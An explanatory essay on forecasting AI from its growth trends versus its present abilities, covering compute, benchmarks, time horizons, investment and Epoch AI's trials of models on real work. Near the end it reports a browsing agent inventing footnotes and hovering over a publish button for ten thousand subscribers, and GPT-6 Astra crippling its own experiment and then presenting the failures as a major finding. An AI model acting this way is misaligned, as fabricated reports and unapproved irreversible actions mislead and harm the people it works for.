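# Judging AI by its trajectory or by its present abilities, and the part played by investment and training data

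## What it means to judge AI by its trajectory or by its present abilities

Some people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) start from what current systems can and cannot do, and expect a new ability only when there is some direct sign of it. Others start from how fast the systems are improving and how much money, computing power and research effort developers are putting into the next ones. Samuel Hammond calls the first group empiricists and the second extrapolators in *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026). Hammond, an extrapolator himself, attributes repeated underestimates of AI to "exponential blindness", a failure to grasp how quickly things grow when they keep doubling.

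Forecasting a technology from its growth curve is much older than AI. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace the habit back to Henry Adams, an American historian who in 1904 drew a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling of coal output. Adams later extended the law to human thought, and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that a technological "singularity", after which human affairs could not go on as before, was more certain than the technical route to it. Fisher and Severini conclude that the dispute over AI is mostly philosophical, a clash of beliefs about how technology changes over the long run. That describes Vinge's argument well, but it is less true of the present dispute, since much of it concerns things one can measure, such as how long developers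 can go on multiplying their spending.

### How developers make a model, and how they measure it

A current AI model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, or weights, that together turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. In *pre-training*, developers have the network predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text (often images and audio too), and an algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the weights after each mistake. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which was written with guidance from over 100 experts.

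*Reinforcement learning*, or training by reward, comes afterwards. The model attempts many tasks, and the algorithm makes whatever earned a reward more likely next time. The reward can come from people who rate the answers, or from an automatic check of whether a sum is right or a program works. Developers used automatic checks to build "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and so use more computing power on each question. Bengio and colleagues found that a growing share of the improvement during 2025 came from these later stages of training and from extra computing when the model is used.

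*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For the largest models it has grown about fivefold a year. *Algorithmic progress* means improvements in method that let a model reach the same ability with less training compute. GPT-5, from the company OpenAI, probably took less compute to train than the same company's earlier GPT-4.5, yet it scores higher on a range of tests. *Effective compute* puts the two together:

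effective compute = training compute × gain from algorithmic progress

The second factor is much harder to estimate than the first. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of two to six each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, put the factor at about six by working out how much of the rise in ability more compute explains and attributing the rest to better software. With compute growing fivefold a year, a factor of two to six means that effective compute grows 10 to 30 times a year. After two years, the high estimate (900 times) is nine times the low one (100 times). Multiplying the two factors also assumes that a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale.

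A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. Ho and colleagues point out that a benchmark measures ability only over a narrow range, because very weak models all score near zero and very strong ones all score near 100%. Models now pass through the range in between quickly. Ho and colleagues therefore give each model a number for capability and each benchmark a number for difficulty, much as chess ratings cover both players and puzzles. A model's expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. Fitting around 40 benchmarks and 200 models together produces a common scale, which the research group Epoch AI maintains as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scale has the same faults as the benchmarks it is built from. Developers can tune a model to a benchmark, and test questions can leak into the training text,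 so a model with a high score may not do as well at ordinary work.

### Level, rate and inputs

People often conflate three kinds of evidence about AI's future: how capable AI is now, how fast its abilities are changing, and the growth of its *inputs* (money, chips, energy, researchers' work and data).

At the end of 2025, judging AI by its present abilities and judging it by its trajectory led to different conclusions about software work. AI systems could complete, four times out of five, programming tasks that take a human expert about half an hour. A pop-up advertisement on a website could derail a whole task, and Bengio and colleagues judged reliable automation of long or complex work infeasible for the time being. But the *time horizon*, meaning the length of task, in a human expert's working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability, had been doubling about every seven months.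 If that continued, systems would finish tasks lasting several days by 2030. There would be enough chips and electricity for training compute to keep growing at its recent pace until about 2030, but that growth also depended on continued funding. A leading training run already cost around $500 million in computing alone, and the next generation would cost $1–10 billion.

In this case the evidence about present abilities went out of date fastest. The same authors listed mathematics that needs novel insight among the things AI could not do. In August 2026 Michael Dickens wrote, in Philosophical Multicore's *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026), that AI was settling century-old conjectures every week. But present abilities are sometimes the better guide. Passenger aircraft got faster quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, so a forecaster in 1960 would have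 done better to look at the aircraft then flying than to extend the curve.

### The two arguments

The *trajectory argument* holds that AI's rate of improvement, and the inputs behind it, say more about its future than its present abilities do. Set out in steps, it runs:

- T1. AI's abilities have improved quickly for years, and have come to include tasks that earlier systems could not do at all.
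- T2. Growing inputs caused much of that improvement.
- T3. Inputs will keep growing for some years at something like their recent pace.
- T4. Further inputs will keep buying further ability, including the abilities that AI now lacks.
- T5. Therefore AI will before long do much that it cannot do now, and its rate of improvement and its inputs are the better guide to its future.

The *capability argument* holds that forecasts should rest on what current systems demonstrably can and cannot do:

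- C1. What systems do and fail to do is the most direct evidence anyone has about AI.
- C2. Some failures have persisted while benchmark scores rose, and they may come from the method itself, in which case more inputs will not cure them.
- C3. A trend shows that something improved over the range that people measured. It does not show that the improvement will continue, or that the thing measured is the thing that matters.
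- C4. Therefore a forecast should credit AI with a new ability only where there is evidence of that ability, or a known way to produce it.

A person can accept both T1 and C1. The conflict starts with T3 and T4, which people who hold C2 and C3 deny or at least do not accept. T4 combines two claims. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates the question of whether more compute and data will keep producing gains from the question of whether those gains lead to general intelligence or to something short of it. A person can be confident about the first and doubtful about the second. According to Fisher and Severini, the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar distinction in 2009. He thought that current trends would probably continue and that machine superintelligence was probably feasible, but he treated neither as guaranteed.

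The capability argument is compatible with AI continuing to improve, and the trajectory argument doesn't depend on predicting what AI will learn next or when. Dickens says he is not strongly predicting which skills AI will gain, or in what order. He objects to the forecast that AI will keep getting better at code and mathematics but learn nothing else. Given how many skills AI picked up between 2021 and 2026, he considers that the bold prediction. Someone who holds C4 would answer that each new skill needs its own evidence. So a good part of the disagreement is about the burden of proof, which more data alone will not settle.

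The machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini declined to choose between the two approaches in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (March 2025). He wrote that he would not be surprised if models beat human experts at most economically useful cognitive work within three to five years, or if after five years they were merely better and cheaper in the usual way.

### What investment does in the trajectory argument

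In the trajectory argument, investment causes progress, shows what informed people believe, and makes stopping costly. Evidence that it does one of these things is not necessarily evidence that it does another.

Investment contributes to AI progress by paying for the chips, electricity, researchers and data used in training (see T2 and T3). Results follow spending more closely in AI than in most technologies because of *scaling laws*, the measured patterns in how a model's performance improves as compute and data grow. Bengio and colleagues report that these patterns have held over six orders of magnitude of model size, but warn that they may break down beyond the range observed so far and that they predict technical scores, not usefulness. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved in line with the scaling laws. If investors pulled back, growth in training compute would slow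 substantially, and progress would depend much more on better methods.

Spending can also be a sign of belief. A company that invests heavily in AI has presumably looked hard at whether AI will keep improving, and it loses money if it is wrong. Sarma and colleagues call this the market weight signal in their report for the research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of the report's text, and staff checked it. The report rates capital investment "high" for robustness, meaning that the signal is consistent and independent, not that it predicts dates well. This rating conflicts somewhat with the report's own objections. The firms that spend most are often the ones that make the boldest forecasts, so their spending is hardly independent confirmation of those forecasts. A firm may also spend because it fears a rival's success, even if it thinks success is unlikely.

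A critic in the forum discussion *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* adds that the growth in AI revenue is as consistent with an investment bubble, or with useful but narrow products, as with the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. The critic also says that only a small minority of professional investors expect AGI soon. There is also a risk of double counting, because if investors formed their view from the rising curves in T1, their money adds little to T1.

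The remaining role of investment is commitment, since a chip factory takes three to five years to build and the owner of a finished data centre has every reason to use it. Rivalry adds to this commitment. Fisher and Severini argue that belief in transformative AI creates pressure to get there first, which helps to bring it about. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law, the doubling of chips' computing power about every two years, as a precedent. It began as an observation, and chipmakers then adopted it as a plan. But commitment gives T3 only limited support, because a finished data centre can hold compute near its present level for some years, while T3 requires compute to keep multiplying, and every further multiple requires new money.

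### What depends on the answer

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they leave people exposed to harm. The capability argument supports waiting for a demonstrated problem, while the trajectory argument supports starting now, because expert evaluation teams and retraining schemes take years to set up. Sarma and colleagues would decide by subject, basing security measures on abilities demonstrated before a model's wide release and labour policy on observed changes in work, provided that governments prepare the means to respond beforehand. People choosing a career face the same problem. Dickens, in Philosophical Multicore, recalls those who in 2023 trained themselves as "LLM whisperers", experts in phrasing requests to language models, a skill that lost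 most of its value within a couple of years. He is just as wary of leaving software for a manual trade on the assumption that robots will stay clumsy. For safety planners, a safeguard that relies on a model being unable to do something works only until the model can do it. But planning for abilities that never arrive takes researchers away from the systems people are already using.

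## The case for judging AI by its trajectory

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of the trajectory argument in June 2024. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that it was "strikingly plausible" that models would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He said this required believing only in "straight lines on a graph". The graph showed effective compute over time on a logarithmic scale, where each step up is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude, so a quantity that multiplies at a steady rate makes a straight line. In Aschenbrenner's account, the few people who foresaw the leap from OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023 did so simply by trusting that the line would continue.

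Later writers kept the method and, between them, added five reasons to expect the trend to continue. First, fast growth looks negligible until late. Second, AI systems gain new skills as well as improve at old ones. Third, money already committed will pay for the next generations of models. Fourth, running today's models produces data for training their successors. Fifth, developers are paid to fix the flaws that people point to.

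### Growth that looks negligible until late

Hammond, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, compares the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 to the sea drawing back from a beach before a tsunami, while most beachgoers carried on as before. By 2026, he writes, most had left the beach, but many still thought they could ride out the wave in a high-rise.

Julian Schrittwieser, who worked on the game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind and is now at the AI company Anthropic, compares AI progress to the spread of COVID-19. His September 2025 post, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, answered claims that AI progress had stalled. According to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, he recalled that politicians and journalists failed to take the pandemic seriously long after the growth in cases had made its timing and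 scale obvious. The comparison is awkward in one respect. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* points out that total cases in an epidemic follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and then levels off.

Growth rates can matter more than starting positions. If A starts at 10 and grows by 10% a year, while B starts at 1 and doubles every year, B will be ahead after four years.

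| Year | A | B | A's lead | A divided by B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.0 | 1 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 11.0 | 2 | 9.0 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 12.1 | 4 | 8.1 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 13.3 | 8 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 14.6 | 16 | −1.4 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 16.1 | 32 | −15.9 | 0.5 |

After a year A's lead is exactly what it was at the start, and after two years it has barely shrunk. Yet B overtakes A before the fourth year is out, and a year later it is about twice as large. Someone who watched the ratio in the last column would have seen this coming, because the ratio falls by the same factor every year. The crossing comes when 2ᵗ = 10 × 1.1ᵗ, which gives

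t = ln(10) / ln(2 / 1.1) ≈ 3.9 years.

The starting lead appears in this formula only through its logarithm. If A began 100 times ahead instead of 10 times, B would need 7.7 years to catch up, so a lead ten times as large delays the crossing by less than four years. The growth rates matter a great deal. If B grew by 50% a year instead of doubling, the crossing would take 7.4 years even with the original lead. If B doubled for three years and then slowed to A's 10%, it would never catch up and would stay at about 60% of A's size. The example's case for looking at rates therefore depends on the rates lasting, and the first three rows of the table are not enough to tell whether they will.

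Training compute multiplies every year, while test scores have risen in something closer to a straight line. Benjamin Todd, in *The Case for AGI by 2030* (April 2025), describes the usual pattern, in which each tenfold increase in training compute has brought a steady gain in performance. The time horizon is the main measure of ability that has itself been doubling, which is why people who make the trajectory argument rely on it so heavily.

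Hammond's favourite example of exponential blindness is a preprint from early 2026, in which researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that the apparent exponential in time horizons was an S-curve about to flatten. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models the same day, and Hammond thinks these debunked the paper "in real time". Measurements by METR, the research group that maintains the time-horizon data, were hard to reconcile with an imminent plateau. The newsletter issue *AI 157 Burn the Boats* gives time horizons of 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 6.5 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, but warns that both figures are very noisy. Schrittwieser had predicted that models would work on their own for a full working day by mid-2026, and one of them did so months early on this measure, which uses a 50% success rate. The results showed that the curve had not begun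 to flatten, though it may do so later.

If AI abilities arrive suddenly, weak performance today is a poor guide to performance next year, whereas a gradual rise gives people time to notice. METR's work suggested that models can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) challenges that view, and noted in April that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects.

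### New skills, and old flaws

In Philosophical Multicore, Dickens objects to treating AI's skills as fixed because those skills are so recent. In 2021 models could not do arithmetic reliably, and they wrote code in short snippets that a person had to check. They have written code on their own only since 2025. He is therefore sceptical of projects, especially multi-year ones, that plan to use AI for what it does well now and leave the rest to people. The method for using AI will probably be obsolete before the project ends, and AI will probably have improved at the remaining work too.

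Todd adds cases in which models passed a limit that experts had named. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this from text. Within two months GPT-3.5 could easily answer a question about this. A single right answer is weak evidence of a general grasp of physical objects, and Todd picked the example because the prediction failed. He also gives broader evidence from GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with doctorates in the field can mostly answer but others mostly cannot, even with half an hour of searching on Google. GPT-4 did only slightly better than chance on it in 2023. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, scored 70% the following year, about level with the specialists.

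Most of these skills involve work done on a computer, with answers that someone can check quickly. The record is therefore a good reason to expect more skills of this sort, but a weaker reason to expect others, such as manual ones. Dickens would not be surprised if robot electricians outdid the best human ones by 2029, but he offers no trend in robotics to support the date. Where answers can be checked quickly, though, AI has overcome limits fast. In August, Dickens conceded in a note that almost all of AI's proofs had been counterexamples, which refute a conjecture, and that few had established one. Three months later, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's Claude model, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

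The most natural explanation for why AI's weak points should improve, rather than its strong points getting stronger, is commercial. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, Ethan Mollick borrows the term "reverse salient" for the one technical or social problem that holds back an entire system. While the problem lasts, it can look as though AI will never do the job. Once AI companies concentrate on the problem and fix it, the whole system jumps forward. Mollick's example is Nano Banana Pro, a Google image generator that combines a good image model with a capable language model, which directs the picture and looks up facts as needed. It could draw otter scientists at a whiteboard explaining a subject that the language model had to research.

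Todd gives an example of how large such a jump can be. An AI agent (a model that acts through software over many steps) needs perhaps 20 steps to book a hotel that fits someone's preferences. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes all 20 with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. At 99% per step, the figure is 82%. A seemingly small improvement in reliability turns a useless product into a useful one, and anyone who judged by finished bookings would have seen little progress beforehand. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects them. An agent that checks its own work would succeed more than 12% of the time even at 90% per step, so its jump would be smaller.

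The idea of a reverse salient relies partly on hindsight, though. One learns that a single weakness was holding a system back when somebody removes it and the system improves. Before then, a flaw that a year's engineering will fix can look the same from outside as one that comes from the method itself. Payment guarantees that developers will try to fix a flaw that customers mind, but not that they will succeed.

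### What money and use contribute

Todd divides recent progress into four sources: larger base models, reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason, more computing time spent on each question, and better software for turning models into agents. All four benefit from more computing power, which investment pays for. If one source disappoints, developers can shift their spending to another, so progress need not stop. When chatbots seemed to stall in 2024, reasoning models were just starting to work. The Chinese company DeepSeek probably spent only about $1 million on computing for the reinforcement learning stage of its R1 model, so richer companies could repeat that stage at a thousand times the scale with money they already had.

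Todd's case for the next few years rests on data centres already under construction. He expected training runs to cost about $10 billion by 2028, which the largest technology companies could pay for out of profits. After that, revenue from better models has to pay for the next, larger training run. Todd calls this a race because each run costs several times as much as the one before. If revenue falls behind, the money runs out before the models improve enough to attract more. The committed money therefore supports perhaps two more generations of models, and funding for later ones depends on how good those turn out to be.

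Todd describes a similar loop for training data. A developer can give a model 100,000 mathematics problems, keep the solutions that reach the right answer, and train the next model on them. The next model can then solve harder problems, which yields better training data. Because the developer discards the wrong answers, this avoids the worry that models degrade when they learn from their own output. Another technique is to let a model think for a long time about a question and then train a new model to give the resulting answer straight away. The new model can do better still when it also gets more time to think, and the developer repeats the process. DeepMind used essentially this technique to make AlphaZero superhuman at the board game Go within days, without any records of human play.

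Both techniques need computing power and a way to check answers, but not customers, so they fit the argument from money better than the popular idea that the company with the most users will pull ahead. Customers matter more for agents. When an agent makes a purchase or finishes some other task, the developer can reward whatever led to the success and add the record of it to the training data. Todd calls the world "an unending source of data" for agents. But he also says that reinforcement learning will be slower in areas such as business strategy or writing, where nobody can tell quickly whether an attempt succeeded, and he considers how well it will work there a crucial open question.

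### From "AI will keep improving" to a date

These points do not all support the same conclusion. The conclusion that AI will keep improving for a few more years requires little more than the evidence about investment. Developers are going to spend much more on computing and research, and so far more of both has produced better models. Data from use would help, but models improved greatly before agents were completing many tasks for customers. The conclusion that AI will become broader as well as better also requires the record of new skills or some reason to think that developers will fix the weak points. The point about negligible beginnings is only a reason not to assume that a weak ability is improving slowly, and it is no evidence that improvement will continue.

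A forecast that AI will have a given ability by a given date must also assume that the rate of growth will hold until then and that some known level of the measured quantity is enough for the ability. Aschenbrenner assumed both. According to the *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expected effective compute to grow by three to six orders of magnitude over four years, including gains from better tools and other improvements. He reasoned that another jump the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 could produce an expert worker, since that jump had produced something like a smart high-school student.

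The growth premise is reasonable but imprecise. Todd estimates that effective compute grew by a factor of about 300,000 from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If growth stays steady, a second jump of that size would take 3.7 years at the top of Aschenbrenner's range of growth rates and 7.3 years at the bottom. Starting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the jump would be complete in late 2026 or mid-2030.

The step from student to expert is less certain, because no one measured it. Aschenbrenner assumes that equal multiples of compute produce equal advances along the path of human development. GPT-4 resembled a smart high-school student in some ways, such as exam results, but it couldn't hold down a summer job as a student could. There is no particular reason why the next multiple of compute should produce an expert worker. People who reason from the difficulty of each task, such as the researcher Ege Erdil,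 disagree with Aschenbrenner on this point.

Time horizons are a better measure because their units are hours of human work, but they leave some of the same uncertainty. If a forecaster starts from the 14.5 hours measured for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, tasks lasting a working month, about 167 hours, are 3.5 doublings away. At the long-run pace of seven months per doubling, AI will complete them around March 2028. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, cites a newer METR estimate of three to four months per doubling since 2024, which moves the date to between January and April 2027. If the noisy starting figure were twice the true one, the forecast would be off by only one doubling. The choice of rate matters more here than the measurement of present ability, as in the example of A and B. But even with the right date, the forecaster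 would know only when AI will complete well-specified, month-long software tasks half the time, which is much less than an employer would want before handing over a job.

Williams thinks that people who expect imminent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the most capable humans, are right about where AI is heading, and that the best objections concern how fast it will get there and how far it will go. Todd is also more cautious about dates than his title might suggest. He gives roughly even odds to AI transforming the world by 2030, and says his estimate varies from day to day between 30% and 80%. He thinks the strongest argument against him is that AI will master clearly defined tasks but remain poor at long, messy ones that depend on a lot of context, because those are hard to check and so hard to train for. His main reply is the lengthening time horizon. The strength of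 that reply depends on the tasks METR uses, and a critic in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* complains that people read the graph as showing rapid growth in general ability, when METR's own staff describe it with many more caveats.

### Self-interest

Many who make the trajectory argument profit when others believe it. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, and he then launched an investment fund for AGI alongside his essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Schrittwieser works for a company whose value depends on its future models. Todd opens his case with quotes about how close AGI is from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who must persuade investors to pay for the next training run.

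This objection is strongest against claims that outsiders cannot check, such as what unreleased models can do, and against the judgement that a particular level of compute will be enough for a particular ability. Aschenbrenner's 2027 date depends heavily on that kind of judgement. But anyone can check the arithmetic of doubling, and people outside the companies test the models. Not everyone who makes the argument works for an AI company, either. Hammond writes for a think tank, and Williams notes that AI pioneers and people with strong forecasting records take imminent superintelligence seriously. He adds that even company insiders deserve some hearing, since they have built a technology that works.

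Investors who back a forecast of AGI with money show that they sincerely believe it, but their investment is an imprecise bet on the forecast. A fund that holds shares in companies supplying AI data centres makes money if spending on data centres rises, whether or not AGI ever arrives, and loses money if the market falls a year before the forecast comes true.

### Circular evidence

The other objection is the risk of double counting, which arises when investors have formed their view from the same rising curves that their spending is supposed to confirm. In the notation of probability, let F be the forecast, T the trend and S the spending. If investors decided on the basis of T alone, then

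P(F | T and S) = P(F | T).

Someone who has already taken the trend into account should be no more confident after learning about the spending. If ten companies each build a data centre because they read the same graph, their decisions are not ten independent pieces of evidence for the trend.

Spending is independent evidence only to the extent that investors know something the public does not. AI companies have such knowledge because they see their unreleased models and their customers' orders, and a company that keeps spending after disappointing private results is taking an expensive risk. Outside shareholders mostly lack this knowledge, and someone who expects useful office software may buy the same shares as someone who expects machines that outthink people.

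Investment can still produce progress even when it isn't evidence that progress will continue, because a chip does the same number of calculations whether its buyer was well informed or was following the crowd. But investment also depends on progress. If progress disappointed for a year or two, funding would probably fall, and progress would then slow further. A forecaster who treats steady progress and growing investment as independent reasons to expect the trend to continue will therefore underestimate the chance that both slow together. Todd allows for this in his forecast. He expects growth in computing to run into limits of money, electricity and chip production between about 2028 and 2032, unless AI has by then become useful enough to pay for its own continued growth, and he considers a sharp slowdown about as likely as a breakthrough.

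## The case for judging AI by what it can do now

The case for judging AI by its present abilities rests mainly on doubt that AI will achieve the field's goals just because it keeps getting better. This doubt is almost as old as the field. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called inferring eventual success from steady progress the first-step fallacy, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the idea against AI optimists for decades.

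### Whether early success lies on the way

The fallacy is to picture AI research as a single line with true AI at the far end, so that any better program counts as progress towards it. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey did get closer to the moon, but calling its climb a first step assumes that more climbing would get it there.

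The expert systems in Mitchell's history of the field fit the analogy well. In the 1980s, specialists wrote down the rules of their trade, and programmers turned those rules into software. Governments put large sums into related projects, including Japan's Fifth Generation project and the Strategic Computing Initiative in the United States. The systems failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists also relied on common sense that they were unaware of and so had never written down. By the end of the decade, the funding was gone. Heavy investment by informed people had not indicated whether the approach would work.

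Early success misleads people partly because they judge a task's difficulty by how much effort it takes them. Adults find chess hard and walking down a crowded pavement easy, but for machines the reverse has been true, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. A machine that does something hard for people therefore looks closer to general intelligence than it is. Names also mislead people. Mitchell recalls that in 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott advised researchers who had called a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" to rename it "G0034" and see whether anyone still believed that it understood. She applies the same advice to benchmarks, because a model that beats people on a "reading comprehension" test may have found statistical shortcuts to the answers.

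Mitchell left open whether bigger networks and more data could overcome these weaknesses. Since 2021, developers have kept using neural networks, made them larger and added training by reward, and the resulting systems write software and prove theorems. The comparison to a monkey climbing a tree to get to the moon fits AI's progress poorly, at least over that period.

Carlini, who once held the first-step view, has a more general reply. He argues that physics explains why neither a tower nor a hot-air balloon can reach the moon, but nobody has a comparable explanation for language models. Critics instead name something that models will never do, then name something else when models do it. He asks anyone who believes in a ceiling to commit in advance to a specific ability that would change their mind if models achieved it. Models have since exceeded limits that he predicted himself. Around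 2021, for example, he was confident that a system trained to predict the next word could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs.

In March 2025 he suggested some possible limits on AI for people who had none in mind. Perhaps models could never learn a new game from its rules, produce anything better than their training data, or reason more than a fixed number of steps ahead. He noted that research had already partly overcome all three. For instance, language models trained on weak players' chess games can play at a higher level than any game in their training data. He took most seriously the possibility that models cannot create new knowledge, but AI has since done so in mathematics.

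People have been predicting limits on what AI can do since at least Dreyfus. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked Dreyfus's suggestion that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong, which robots now play.

There may still be a ceiling even if nobody can name it. Carlini himself expects something fundamental to get in the way of exponential growth in ability, though he admits he has no idea what it will be and isn't sure which side has the burden of proof. The first-step argument doesn't need a ceiling, only the lack of a demonstrated route, so the long list of failed predictions hurts the credibility of the people who made them more than it weakens the argument.

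### Trends without a known cause

Anyone who extends a trend assumes that its causes will continue, and if they don't know those causes, they can't say what would end the trend.

Carlini illustrates this with NASA. The agency began in 1958 with 0.1% of the US federal budget. Its funding rose tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four. It put a person in space in 1961 and people on the moon before the end of the decade. An intelligent observer in the mid-1960s might well have expected a moon base and a landing on Mars. Instead, the space programme's share of government spending halved within about five years and never recovered, and nobody walked on the moon for five decades after 1972. Nobody could have predicted this from NASA's achievements alone. Someone who asked what was driving the progress would have found that it relied on a budget that produced no revenue and depended on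 political will, and would at least have known to watch political support for the programme.

The trend in AI is less mysterious than this argument requires. Scaling laws relate a model's performance to its compute and data, but researchers lack a theory of which abilities will appear at a given level of compute. So the objection bears mainly on T4, the premise that more inputs will produce the abilities AI now lacks, and has little bearing on T3, which is about the inputs themselves.

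Even an unexplained trend gives some reason to expect more of the same. Sailors predicted the tides long before Newton explained them. Knowing the causes can also mislead. An engineer in the age of vacuum tubes could have proved from physics that a million of them would never fit into a square inch, and concluded that computers would soon stop improving, without foreseeing that transistors would replace the tubes. But when a trend is unexplained, we can't tell from the trend alone when it will end.

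### Abilities that may be missing altogether

An AI system can have a high average score across many abilities and still lack one of them entirely. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (2025) that language models lack one thing that makes employees valuable, the ability to get better at the job. He had spent more than a hundred hours building tools from language models for his own work, such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. The models were passable at these tasks on the first day but had not improved months later. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving written notes to the next, which wouldn't work however good the notes were.

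Patel expected AI to keep improving, with a model that learns on the job as easily as a person arriving by about 2032. But he argued that today's models would have less effect than one would expect from their test scores, even after years of effort to build them into offices.

A related gap is that AI needs more examples than people do to learn a skill. A teenager can learn to drive passably in ten or twenty hours, while self-driving cars took decades. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, best known for its "AI 2027" scenario, treats this gap as a matter of degree and calls the underlying quantity data efficiency. The group sees no reason to assume that AI's data efficiency will stay at its current level or stop improving at the human level.

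Results from 2026 favour that view. Latent Space reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player must work out by playing. The improvement over older models is harder to judge because, according to MindStudio, Astra ran with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next and the older models did not. The organisation behind the test called the result a step change in interactive reasoning but not proof of general intelligence.

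Commercial video games provide a second check. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. The game is nearly ten years old, so the models' training text contained plenty about it. Epoch AI's researchers therefore tried the sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of runs at the hardest setting, while top human players win about 95%. Models can learn something new from little information, though not yet as well as the best people. Neither game tests the ability Patel described, which is getting better at a job over months.

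### Trying the models on real work

If models lack abilities that matter, the gaps should show when they attempt somebody's actual job, even if benchmarks don't detect them. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) starts from the fact that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of realistic tasks from across the US economy, soon after the benchmark's release, yet the economic effects of AI remained muted. Anson Ho, the Epoch researcher who ran the trial, attributes this mismatch to the need to test models quickly and often, which favours tidy tasks with a clear end.

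In February Ho gave AI agents three pieces of his own work, and they failed at all of them. Claude Code built a working copy of an interactive economic model, but the copy's predictions differed wildly from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 drafted an article and revised it after Ho sent about forty comments over two rounds. The revisions fixed some problems but introduced others, and Ho thought he would do better to rewrite the article from scratch. The third task was to move a finished article onto two websites, which is dull work that takes Ho two hours. ChatGPT's browsing agent copied the text to one of them and made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have published the result to more than ten thousand subscribers.

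Epoch expanded the trial in October. Mantell and Stewart describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Six models each got roughly the context a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. They had one attempt per task and no human help. Epoch graded the results against the standards it applies to its staff, and a score of 100% means Epoch could safely hand the task over.

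Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that a task scored at 65% is still a failed task. The score does not mean that the job is 65% automated, because the models may have collected the easy points. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a major finding about the models it was testing.

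In November Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported on six models, including two new ones. None met the employee standard on any task. The average scores of the leaders in each round were:

| Round | Model | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 65% |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 65% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 82% |
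| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 65% |

Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

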